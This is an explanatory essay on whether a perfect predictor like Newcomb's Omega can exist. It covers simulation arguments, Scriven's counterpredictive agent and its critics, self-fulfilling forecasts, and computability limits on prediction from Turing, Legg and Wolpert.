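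The real agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). They are highest when p is about 0.99983, because a single copy that takes both boxes cannot change the majority, while a real agent who takes both gets an extra $1,000. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. An agent who knows the set-up and gives herself a one-in-four chance of being the real one arrives at the same p.

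The eight cents matter only for the theory. Some arguments for one-boxing seem to treat the agent and her copies as one person who must make the same choice every time, but here being able to choose differently is an advantage.

### What the result depends on

Neal's calculation assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is false, the simulation might be a zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The agent could then observe that she is conscious, conclude that she is the real one, and take both boxes, as CDT usually recommends. Neal thinks she should treat a zombie simulation like a prediction from statistics about people of her type. But the simulation would go through the same steps as she does, "conclude" that it was real and take both boxes, so she would find the opaque box empty.

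Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument may not need a conscious copy, because whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves. If so, she should allow that she might be the prediction, even if Omega never simulates her. This would extend the argument to any sufficiently accurate Omega, but it is a strong assumption. A slip of paper with "one box" written on it may match her choice perfectly, and it is hard to see what it would mean for her to be the slip of paper.

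The even odds come from a principle that Elga defends in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his example, Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, and Elga argues that he should then think it as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk by treating a question on which we have no probabilities as if it were a fair lottery. He also objects that they tend to become incoherent in some paradoxical cases.

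The dispute affects the $499,500 figure but has little effect on which choice is better. If she thinks she is the copy with probability c, her expected gain from taking one box is c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000, which is positive whenever c is more than 1 in 1,001. To defend two-boxing, a critic must show that she should be almost certain she is real, not just that the odds are uneven. Someone who thinks she should have no definite probability at all would need a different rule for choosing.

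Cooper and colleagues give an example where the agent's chance of being a simulated copy is disputed. Omega tosses a coin. After heads it fills the box at random, and after tails it simulates the agent and bases the box's contents on the copy's choice, so it is right 75% of the time. She might reason that she was going to face the boxes however the coin fell, so heads is still as likely as tails and her chance of being the copy is 1/4. Or she might give equal weight to the three positions she could be in (real after heads, real after tails, or the copy after tails), which makes the chance 1/3. CDT favours taking one box by $249,250 if the chance is 1/4 and by about $332,667 if it is 1/3.

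She doesn't have to be sure that Omega uses simulation. Neal assumes that she knows it does, or infers it because nothing else would explain such accuracy. But if she gives simulation only a 1% chance, and splits that evenly between being real and being the copy, her probability of being the copy is 0.5%, about five times what she needs. This answers part of the worry about exact abstractions, because she would need good evidence that Omega has one before she could safely take both boxes.

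The remaining assumption is that the copy cares what the real agent gets. Omega will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the copy has chosen, so the copy will never spend any of the money. If the agent would care about nothing were she the copy, she should choose as if she were real, and EDT and CDT again recommend different choices. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real agent's and the copy is never sure that it isn't her. He adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who didn't care about a near-duplicate would have little reason to care about her own future self.

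People who think that personal survival is all or nothing may not accept this assumption, but a weak version is enough. At even odds, the copy only has to value a dollar in the real agent's hands at more than a tenth of a cent. In his 2006 paper, Neal also mentions an agent who had always intended to give the money to charity. She and her copy want the same thing, whatever they think about personal identity.

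Cooper and colleagues asked how far the approach extends beyond Newcomb's problem. They proved that if the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each option, some beliefs about where she might be always make CDT compatible with the policy she would have wanted to commit to in advance. This means only that if she expects to follow the policy, CDT gives her no reason to depart from it. Other policies can pass the same test, including the worst available policy in one of their examples.

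They also proved that in at least one problem where the prediction jumps, no reasonable theory of these beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy. Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who chooses at random creates such a jump, since even the smallest chance of two-boxing takes the agent from a full box to an empty one. So fully accepting that she might be a copy doesn't guarantee a CDT agent the best policy in every problem with an Omega.

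### Agents that are programs

If the agent is a program on an ordinary computer, Omega can copy its state exactly, so the trouble with measurement disappears. If the program deliberates in a closed artificial environment, Omega can copy the program and the environment and run them on a faster machine. Neal says Omega could then easily get a perfect prediction before the original program "enters" the room.

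Running a copy works even for the machine that runs rule 30 before choosing, as long as Omega's computer finishes the million steps first. Aaronson points out that a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent it predicts. The prediction can still fail if there is a hardware fault or if the copy receives different input from the original. If the program reads a clock, Omega must give the copy the same readings. If it takes random numbers from a physical source or watches the street through a camera, Omega has to know that input in advance.

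A perfect predictor is feasible for at least some agents, including very complicated ones that model themselves. If a program reads its own source code, reasons about Omega and revises its decision, its copy will do the same.

Neal calls this an interesting problem but not the standard one, which is about how human beings should decide. He doubts that the right choice for an AI must be the right choice for a person. The digital case also raises questions that he thinks the human case does not, such as whether running a program and its duplicate in identical environments produces two conscious beings or one. If the answer is two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also produces two. If the answer is one, he asks whether a barely perceptible difference in colour between the environments would change it to two.

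The choice of boxes may not depend on the answers to these hard questions about consciousness. If there are two beings, the calculation above favours taking one box, provided that each cares about the payout. If there is only one, its decision determines both Omega's prediction and which boxes the being takes, so it is choosing between $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both.

There is also a case that decision theory ought to cover such agents. EDT and CDT tell an agent how to choose given its beliefs, options and preferences, whatever the agent is made of. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* goes further and represents the decision-maker as a computational process, alongside other processes whose results are correlated with its own. The theory recommends taking one box, and the agent doesn't need to consider whether it is a copy. Cooper and colleagues explain that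 in the simulation argument the agent influences either the prediction or the actual choice, depending on whether she is the copy or the original, whereas approaches like Yudkowsky's treat one decision as influencing both.

Neal is right that a result about programs doesn't automatically carry over to people. Aaronson hopes that it doesn't, because he thinks the puzzles about copies would go away if something in physics prevented anyone from copying a mind the way we copy a program. But he warns that wanting to avoid the puzzles is no evidence that physics prevents such copying. A program is still as suitable as a person for testing whether a perfect Omega can exist at all.

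The program's environment also must not reveal Omega's forecast. If the original program will see the forecast before choosing, the copy has to see it too, so Omega would have to show the copy a forecast that Omega has not yet made.

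## Agents that set out to falsify a prediction

When an agent will see Omega's forecast before choosing, Omega can run a copy of her twice, showing it the forecast "one box" in one run and "both boxes" in the other. Omega can then announce a forecast that the copy fulfilled. An agent who ignores forecasts fulfils one of the two, and an agent who does whatever is forecast fulfils both. But a counterpredictive agent, who does the opposite of any prediction she learns about, fulfils neither, so Omega has no true forecast to announce even though it knows exactly how she would react to each one.

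The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that such an agent could defeat even a predictor that told her nothing.

### Scriven's proof

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined an agent who works out the prediction for herself and then violates it. He made three assumptions about her:

- She chooses rationally between two or more options, and can take any of them.
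- She cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option she gets. If her best option is worth $1,000 more to her than her worst, then doing something unpredicted must be worth more than $1,000 to her.
- She knows all the information that the predictor will use, and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

The predictor is also rational, and reaches its prediction by inference from that information. The proof then goes as follows:

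1. Suppose that the information implies that she will choose option A, and that she really will.
2. The predictor infers this and predicts A.
3. She has the same information and enough time, so she works out that the predictor has predicted A.
4. She wants to falsify the prediction and is able to, so she chooses something else.
5. This contradicts the supposition that she will choose A.

So the information implies either a false prediction or none. If all of it is true, it can't imply anything false, so it implies no prediction. Psychologists already knew that people can falsify a prediction they have heard, and the obvious remedy was to keep it from them. Scriven argued that secrecy doesn't help here, because the prediction can't be made in the first place.

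Even a predictor who knows the agent is contrary can't succeed just by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because she can work out the reversal too. However many times the predictor reverses its prediction, she only has to duplicate the final one and do the opposite.

An onlooker might be able to predict that the agent will do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven replied that she may want to falsify the onlooker's prediction as well, and may know what the onlooker knows. He conceded that she can't falsify everyone's predictions at once. If she has only two options and two people predict different ones, one of them must be right. A predictor might also guess correctly, but Scriven didn't count guesses, because nobody has good reason to rely on one.

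Scriven thought people might be able to explain her choice exactly afterwards, and he did not conclude that it has no cause. But if the physical facts determine what she will do, it is puzzling that a predictor with all those facts and unlimited skill couldn't derive her choice beforehand.

### The hidden premise

David Lewis, who later described the replica, and Jane Shelby Richardson identified a gap in Scriven's proof in their 1966 paper, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The proof requires both the predictor and the agent to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time or memory, that shows only that this predictor wasn't good enough. If the agent runs out first, she never learns the prediction and can't deliberately violate it. Scriven therefore has to assume that the predictor and the agent can both be given enough calculation to finish against each other, which they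 call the Compatibility Premise.

A simple case shows why one might doubt this. Suppose the predictor can calculate for P steps, and the agent can calculate for A steps before she must choose. The predictor simulates the agent, which takes more steps than she takes herself, so it finishes only if P is greater than A. The agent simulates the predictor, so she finishes only if A is greater than P, which means they can't both finish.

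Suppose the predictor can run P steps of computation and the agent can run A. If P is a million and A is a thousand, the agent runs out of steps before she can work out the prediction, and falls back on some other way of choosing. The predictor simulates both her failed attempt and her fallback, so it predicts her correctly. If A is a million and P is a thousand, the predictor has to guess. If the agent can duplicate the guess, she can do the opposite. Otherwise, each is guessing about the other. If P and A are equal, neither finishes simulating the other.

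Lewis and Richardson found no reason to accept the premise, and they considered the strange conclusion it leads to a convincing reason to reject it, though they did not prove that it fails in every case. They explained that the premise is easy to overlook because "both sides can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It might mean that for any agent some predictor has enough, and that for any predictor some agent has enough, and they accepted both of those claims. Scriven needs the other meaning, that a predictor and an agent can both have enough against each other.

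Lewis and Richardson then considered an agent with no limit on her calculation, who puts off choosing until she has either found the prediction or established that the predictor can't finish. She would defeat any predictor that has a limit, whether or not the Compatibility Premise is true. But if an agent can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If the two face each other and either one finishes, the other can eventually duplicate the result and finish too, which would make the premise true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes. The unlimited agent must therefore be capable of calculating for ever. Lewis and Richardson denied that this is possible even in principle, though they allowed that an agent might have any limit, however high. An agent who calculates for ever also never takes either box, and Scriven's own statement of the proof gives her a deadline.

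Scriven's argument still shows that for any given predictor there could be an agent who defeats it, namely one who can calculate enough to duplicate its prediction. It doesn't establish the stronger claim he wanted, that some agent could defeat every predictor. The difference matters for Omega because in Newcomb's problem it only has to be right about the agent in front of it, not every possible agent. If she is human, a superintelligence can presumably calculate far more than she can before she chooses.

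### When the forecast reaches the agent

Extra computing power does not help a predictor that has to reveal its forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red if it receives the prediction "green" and green if it receives the prediction "red". Anyone could build one. Even a predictor with complete knowledge of the box and unlimited time to calculate would fail, because the box responds after receiving the prediction. Unlike Scriven's agent, the box doesn't have to calculate anything about the predictor.

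Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, poses the same problem for a superintelligent predictor called SIP9000. At 11:59 it must press a blue or a red button to predict whether the blue or the red bulb will be lit at noon. A small circuit, the "Negator", detects which button it has pressed and lights the other bulb. SIP9000 knows how the circuit works, so it can tell that pressing blue will light the red bulb. If it decided to press blue and privately noted that the red bulb would light, the note would be correct. It knows which bulb will light but cannot report this correctly with the buttons.

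People can do what the Negator does. Scriven imagined asking someone to predict whether he would turn his head left or right, hearing the prediction, and turning the other way. A sceptic might say that he could not have defied someone who knew everything about him. Scriven answered that an omniscient psychologist would also have to say "left" or "right", so someone who merely guesses has an even chance of giving the psychologist's answer. Over ten rounds, the chance that the guesser never gives the psychologist's answer is only 1 in 1,024. Since Scriven would defy every guess, he would almost certainly defy at least one prediction that the psychologist would have made.

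The box with two lights is a simple deterministic machine, so it can exist in a deterministic world. If a would-be perfect predictor has to show it a forecast, either the predictor fails to give a correct one or the box malfunctions. Ismael argues that determinism doesn't guarantee such a predictor. What happens a minute from now can depend on anything up to a light-minute away, including events whose effects haven't reached the predictor yet. The laws fix the future only given the total state of the world, and nothing inside the world can know that state. This is less of a problem for Omega, which can seal the room and needs to predict only one choice. But sealing the room would not help Omega announce a true forecast to someone determined to falsify it.

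The neuroscientist Donald MacKay raised a related difficulty that applies even to agents who have no wish to be contrary. Suppose a scientist knows the full state of a woman's brain and correctly predicts her choice. If she believed the prediction, her brain would change, and the scientist's description of it would no longer be accurate. She would therefore be wrong to accept the prediction as settled, even though the scientist is right to accept it. The scientist could make a new prediction that allows for the effect of her believing it, but that prediction would be reliable only if she did believe it. Scriven noted that MacKay's argument covers more cases than his own but proves less about each, because the scientist can still predict correctly.

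Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, gives a sharper example. A woman can read your mind, and will snap her fingers shortly after a certain time if and only if you don't believe at that time that she will. If you believe it, she doesn't snap them and you are wrong. If you don't, she does, and you have failed to believe something true. An onlooker who knows what you believe can still predict what she will do. Omega can likewise make a correct forecast that the agent could not correctly believe.

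### A loop built from light

In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) propose an experiment that falsifies predictions about itself. They have not run it, but they describe the apparatus in detail. A beam splitter in an interferometer gives a single photon two possible paths, and a second beam splitter recombines them. A device on one path can shift the photon's phase. The photon reaches detector 0 if there is no shift and detector 1 if the shift is half a wavelength.

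The experiment would run as follows:

1. A computer that controls the apparatus holds a complete description of the experiment, including its own program.
2. It gives this description to the predictor, which must say by a fixed deadline which detector will click.
3. It sets the phase so that the photon will reach the other detector.
4. The photon arrives, and the prediction is wrong.

The photon has to stay in flight until the predictor has answered and the phase has settled. If that took a millisecond, the photon would need about 200 kilometres of optical fibre.

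An ordinary computer could do the same, because this does not depend on quantum uncertainty. Choosing its answer at random would not help the predictor, because the controller reads the answer and does the opposite. Wani and colleagues stress that their result concerns the worst case, and that a predictor could fail here and still do well on almost every ordinary experiment.

Here the controller runs the predictor to get the forecast, as Scriven's agent does. The controller can always finish because the designers know the predictor's deadline in advance and can make the experiment last longer. Lewis and Richardson accepted this part of Scriven's result, that for each predictor one can build something that defeats it. The experiment is still deterministic, apart from faults in the equipment, so a predictor with a later deadline could simulate all of it and get the answer right. Defeating that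 predictor would take a longer experiment.

Wani and colleagues also say that, to prevent the failure, the designers must make sure no analysis of the current experiment can affect its result. They can store the forecast, check it afterwards or use it in a later run, as long as it can't reach the phase shifter in time.

### When an announced forecast can be true

Long before anyone wrote about Omega, economists asked whether a published forecast can be right if people react to it. Herbert Simon concluded in 1954 that it can, and so did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper that year. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that all three looked for a forecast that would come true after people had reacted to it.

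Let p be the announced probability that an agent facing two boxes will take one box, and let f(p) be the probability that she does so after hearing the announcement. The announcement is true if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

If f is continuous, meaning that her response has no sudden jumps, then f(p) = p for at least one p. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and it can't be positive when p is 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where the announcement is true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this to more than two options.

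Suppose Omega tells an agent that it will take one box with probability p, and the agent then takes one box with probability 1 − p. If Omega announces 0.3, for example, the true probability is 0.7. The announcement is correct only if p = 1 − p, which means p = 0.5.

That forecast is true, but it doesn't help Omega decide whether to fill the box, because Omega will be right half the time either way. When R is 0.5, even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

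Now suppose the agent takes one box if the announced probability of one-boxing is below 0.5, and both boxes otherwise. Any announcement below 0.5 makes the true probability 1, and any other makes it 0, so no announcement is correct. Scriven pointed out that elections can have the same kind of jump at 50%. Say a candidate has 52% of the vote, but 4% of voters will desert her if a pollster forecasts that she will win. She loses with 48% if the pollster makes that forecast, and wins with 52% if the pollster makes any other.

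Real agents might not have perfectly sharp jumps in how they respond to a prediction. *Fixed points and free will*, a blog post, discusses a challenge from the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan said that if physics fixes what he will do, someone should be able to give him a prediction that accounts for all his reactions, and he would then do the opposite. The post replies that a program that reads a bit and prints the opposite bit does this too, and nobody thinks it has free will. It adds that physical systems seem to respond continuously. Even a transistor's resistance changes smoothly with the voltage, although textbooks treat it as a switch.

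If that is right, Omega can always announce some true probability, but the announcement may be useless. An agent's chance of taking one box might fall steeply from 1 to 0 as the announced probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Omega could then truthfully announce 0.5, but it would again not know which she will do. If Omega may say only "one box" or "both boxes", it can announce only 1 or 0, and continuity no longer guarantees that either is true.

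### Finding the right announcement

Even if a correct announcement exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the 1954 approach requires the forecaster to know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

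*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can always achieve a weaker goal, making forecasts that match the results on average, even if people's responses change abruptly with the forecast and the forecaster doesn't know them in advance. The method learns from earlier forecasts and their results, and chooses its forecasts partly at random. For example, each person in a crowd might take one box if told that their probability of one-boxing is below 0.5, and both boxes otherwise. Omega tells a random half of them 0.49 and the rest 0.51. The average forecast is 0.5 and half the crowd takes one box, so the forecasts match the results on average, even though everyone who hears 0.49 takes one box and everyone who hears 0.51 takes both. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation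 in what people do. This result is therefore not enough for Omega, which has to be right about individuals.

There may also be several announcements that would each be true if made. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% or 90% would each be true if published, while a forecast of 30% would produce a run with a probability of about 25%. A newspaper that chooses among the three true forecasts helps decide whether the bank fails. An Omega in the same position would partly control the agent's choice, which the usual rules forbid.

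Oesterheld and colleagues show that there is only one fixed point if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the true probability. But a predictor that wants a high score for accuracy may not announce it. Suppose that an agent who is told she will take one box with probability p does so with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only true announcement is 0.5. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard way to reward honest forecasts, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 points whatever happens, while a forecast of certainty scores 1 point if right and −1 if wrong. If Omega falsely announces that she is certain to take one box, she becomes easier to predict, because she then does so 80% of the time, and Omega's expected score rises to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

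### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A predictor can reveal its forecast by acting on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and proves the insurer wrong.

Omega also reveals its prediction if both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The agent can see whether the large box holds the million dollars, and so whether Omega expected her to take only that box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* sets out the four policies she can then follow, instead of the usual two. A one-boxer takes only the large box whatever she sees, and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist does what Omega seems to expect, and a rebel does the opposite.

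| Policy | Sees a full box | Sees an empty box | Which forecasts would be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one | takes one | "one box" |
| Two-boxer | takes both | takes both | "both boxes" |
| Conformist | takes one | takes both | either |
| Rebel | takes both | takes one | neither |

Suppose the rule is that Omega fills the box if and only if the agent will take one box. Omega can't follow this rule with a rebel. If it fills the box, she takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes only the empty box. No amount of intelligence would help, because both options break the rule. With a conformist, either option satisfies the rule, and Omega's choice decides whether she leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000.

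A rebel who sees an empty box must take only that box to prove Omega wrong, which means giving up the $1,000 in the other. By Scriven's second assumption, proving Omega wrong must be worth more than that to her. If the box is full, she doesn't need this motive, because taking both boxes earns her an extra $1,000.

The fix is the same as for Parfit's hitchhiker. Omega predicts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, and fills the box only if she would then take only that box. Every deterministic agent, including the rebel, has a definite response to seeing a full box. Omega shows a copy of the rebel a full box, the copy takes both boxes, and Omega leaves the real box empty. The real rebel then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Omega's prediction was correct, although it was about a situation that never arose.

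Omega could instead test the copy with an empty box. The agent's winnings depend on which test it uses:

| Policy | Omega tests a full box | Omega tests an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The rebel does best with the second test. Her copy takes one box when it sees an empty box, so Omega fills the real box, and she takes both. Any statement of the transparent problem therefore has to specify which response Omega predicts, not just that Omega predicts what you will do.

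### Why the opaque box makes a difference

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so she would make the same choice whether it was full or empty. This means f has the same value whatever Omega has predicted, so it has exactly one fixed point, and exactly one forecast is true. Omega can find that forecast by running the copy once, without showing it a forecast.

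Wanting to prove Omega wrong doesn't help an agent who hasn't seen the prediction. However often she tries to second-guess Omega and changes her mind, Omega's copy of her does the same.

Scriven drew a similar conclusion about God, one of Nozick's candidates for the predictor. He thought God could know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us, or by taking away our ability to want to falsify it. The opaque box keeps the forecast from the agent, as long as looking inside is her only way to learn it. If she had a copy of Omega's program and enough time to run it, she could work out the forecast without opening the box.

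## Computational limits on predicting another agent

Omega still has to work out its forecast, even if it keeps the forecast from the agent. Several theorems limit what any program can work out about other programs. They rule out some predictors, but Omega does not have to be one of those, although some writers on free will conclude from the theorems that nobody can predict our decisions in general.

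### Agents that might never decide

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, sketches the proof, which is a diagonal argument, meaning that it builds a case designed to disagree with any proposed predictor:

1. Suppose that a program H always answers the question correctly.
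2. Write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and asks H whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text.
3. If H answers that it would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers that it would run for ever, D stops.
4. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong and cannot be the program we supposed.

The same construction works for choices. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) describes an agent who runs a predictor on her own program and then chooses the other option. The paper concludes that the predictor never finishes when it has to predict her. If the predictor works by running copies of her, for example, each copy begins by running the predictor, which starts another copy, and so on without end. But the agent is waiting for the same calculation, so she avoids a correct prediction only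 by never taking a box.

If an agent is certain to choose eventually, Omega can predict her choice by running a copy of her until it chooses. The halting problem matters only when some agents may never choose, because Omega cannot always tell whether a copy that is still running after a billion steps will ever finish.

A deadline removes this difficulty, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). Lloyd treats silence after a fixed time as a "no". Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, anyone who hasn't chosen by noon could count as taking both boxes. Omega then runs the copy until noon in the simulation and stops, so the calculation always ends, however complicated the agent is.

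*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) contains a theorem that seems to count more directly against the possibility of Omega. For every agent that is autonomous under the paper's definition, there is some property such that no program can always tell whether the agent will ever acquire it. But this result also depends on the word "ever". Svozil points out that such limits concern unbounded stretches of time and can apply even to a system whose every step can be calculated from the one before.

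In principle, a limit on memory would work as well as a deadline. A closed, deterministic agent with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states. If she hasn't chosen after that many steps, she must have returned to an earlier state, so she will repeat the same states forever and never choose. But 2^100 is about 10^30, so a deadline is much more practical.

### How much work does a prediction take?

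A calculation that is certain to end may still end too late. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, according to which computers can solve some problems in a given amount of time that they can't solve in substantially less. Lloyd applies their proof to agents who have to decide within a time limit:

1. Number all the agents and all the problems they might face. Suppose that some general method can work out what any agent will decide about any problem, and takes no longer than the agents have to decide.
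2. Build an agent who, when she faces problem k, uses the method to find out what agent k would decide about it, and then decides the opposite.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so she meets the deadline too. She is therefore one of the numbered agents, say number 57.
4. When she faces problem 57, she has to decide the opposite of what she herself decides. That is impossible, so no such method exists.

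A general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the agent does, but not necessarily much longer. The 1965 work gave a method that needs roughly T² steps to simulate an agent that takes T steps, so an agent that takes a million steps would require about a trillion. A year later, F. C. Hennie and Stearns reduced this to roughly T × log T, or about 20 million steps for the same agent. According to Aaronson, the theorem rules out only simulations that take significantly fewer steps than the original program.

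Suppose an agent running on a computer deliberates for ten minutes, and the only way to predict her decision is to simulate every step. A predictor with one minute needs a machine ten times as fast as hers, or thirty times as fast if it takes three steps to simulate each of hers. Ten machines as fast as hers won't help if each step depends on the result of the one before. A predictor that examines her a week in advance could use a machine a thousand times slower than hers, but it would also have to foresee anything that might influence her during that week.

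Lloyd draws a stronger conclusion, that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the person deciding. The theorem supports this only for methods that have to work on every agent, and only for some decisions. One of Lloyd's own stories is a counterexample to his conclusion. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew in advance what he would order. Predicting it took her almost no effort, though her method would not have worked on a stranger.

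The physicist Stephen Wolfram suspected that there is, in general, no shortcut for predicting human thought. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) make the related conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the output of any program must, for most programs, go through something like every step of the original, however much time it has. In their example, a machine scans the home of a cook called John and predicts which of thousands of breakfasts he will make. John makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup because he remembers his late Canadian wife. If the conjecture is true and John is typical, the machine must contain something that corresponds to that memory.

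Krumm and Müller found that the conjecture holds for the universal computers in standard textbooks, but they could not settle it in general. A proof would support Neal's view that very accurate prediction requires simulation, at least for an Omega that can predict anyone. It would not rule out a more specialised Omega that uses an exact abstraction of one particular agent.

### What is a truly complex agent?

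We can also measure how hard an agent is to predict by asking how complicated a predictor must be to learn her choices. Shane Legg studied this question in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors guess each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. They have unlimited time, memory and data, and they count as having learned a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes. The sequence could record an agent's choices in repeated plays of Newcomb's problem, with 1 for taking one box and 0 for taking both.

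If a predictor is a computer program that guesses each choice from the earlier ones, another program can produce a sequence that it gets wrong every time. The second program runs the predictor and writes down the opposite of each guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first, and after that predicts that the agent will repeat her last choice. It gets every choice wrong in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, even though the pattern is simple. A predictor that guesses 0 at first and then predicts that she will alternate would get every choice after the first right in that sequence, but it would get every choice wrong in 1, 1, 1, 1. A predictor that guesses at random can still be held to at most half right on average, because the second program can work out which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

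Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The program that defeats a predictor is the predictor with a few extra lines, so it is hardly any longer. A 500-bit predictor therefore can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits, because the sequence that defeats it has a complexity only slightly above 500. In general, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also showed how to build one that is not much more complex than n. For n = 1,000, it needs about 1,020 bits, plus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

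High Kolmogorov complexity does not by itself make an agent hard to predict. Suppose an agent takes her first million choices from a list of random bits, and takes one box every time after that. Any program that reproduces her choices must contain about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses "one box" makes no mistakes once the list runs out. Legg therefore proposed measuring a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest predictor that can learn it. An agent is truly complex in this sense if no simple predictor could ever learn her choices, even with unlimited time and data. Legg proved that sequences like this exist at every level of complexity. A predictor that succeeds on one must already contain information that it could never get by observing the agent.

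Human beings are probably not complex in this sense. Legg proved that a single simple predictor can learn any sequence in which, from some point on, the nth term takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. To remain unpredictable to it, an agent would have to keep exceeding that limit, however long she played. Reaching the limit at the 100th choice would take her about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second.

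That simple predictor would be no use to Omega, though, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to nearly 10^61 steps by the 100th choice. Legg suggests that a more realistic theory would have to restrict both the predictor and whatever it predicts. We could then call an agent truly complex relative to a predictor if nothing simple could learn her choices with that predictor's time and data. Someone could be truly complex relative to a psychologist but not relative to a superintelligence.

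The limit on complexity applies to predictors that learn only from past choices. If Omega can also read the agent's program, it can run the program without any built-in knowledge of the agent. A single, fairly simple Omega could then predict agents far more complex than itself, given enough memory and time.

Legg's paper also restricts what the agent can prove about Omega. In any given consistent system of axioms, nobody can prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to a level of complexity above some limit, even when it does. Legg puts this limit at around 1,000 bits. So the agent may be unable to prove that Omega can learn this generally, and would then have to rely on its record or on knowing that it has copied her.

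### Predicting oneself

Omega would also have difficulty predicting its own future in full. Svozil recounts an argument that the philosopher Karl Popper discussed in 1950, about the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*. Shandy is writing his autobiography, but he takes much longer to describe each part of his life than he took to live it, so he falls further behind as he writes. A computer that tries to predict everything about itself has a similar problem, because its work on the prediction is part of what it has to predict.

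In a related result, Lloyd finds that some agents with a deadline take longer to predict their own decisions than to make them. This does not affect Omega in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, because Omega has to predict the agent's choice and does not have to predict its own.

David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) identifies limits that don't depend on speed. Wolpert considers every history u of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is anything in the universe that has a setup, X(u), and gives a yes-or-no answer, Y(u). The device can infer a property of the universe if, for each value the property might have, there is a setup with which the device correctly answers "Does it have this value?" in every history that contains that setup.

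No device can infer its own answer. Suppose a device is asked "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it did not answer no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it did. If Y(u) is the device's answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, a correct answer would require Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible.

Every prediction device has a question it can't answer, even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even if the device is more powerful than any ordinary computer. Giving the device the right answer in advance doesn't help. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert argues that Laplace's intelligence couldn't avoid this limit by passing the questions it can't answer to a second intelligence, because the two together are just a larger device with an unanswerable question of its own.

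### Can two predictors predict each other?

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, which means that the setup of either one leaves every setup of the other possible. In the 2017 paper he illustrates this with Bob and Alice, who have to answer these questions at the same time:

- Bob: "Is Alice's answer yes?"
- Alice: "Is Bob's answer no?"

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right? |
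|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

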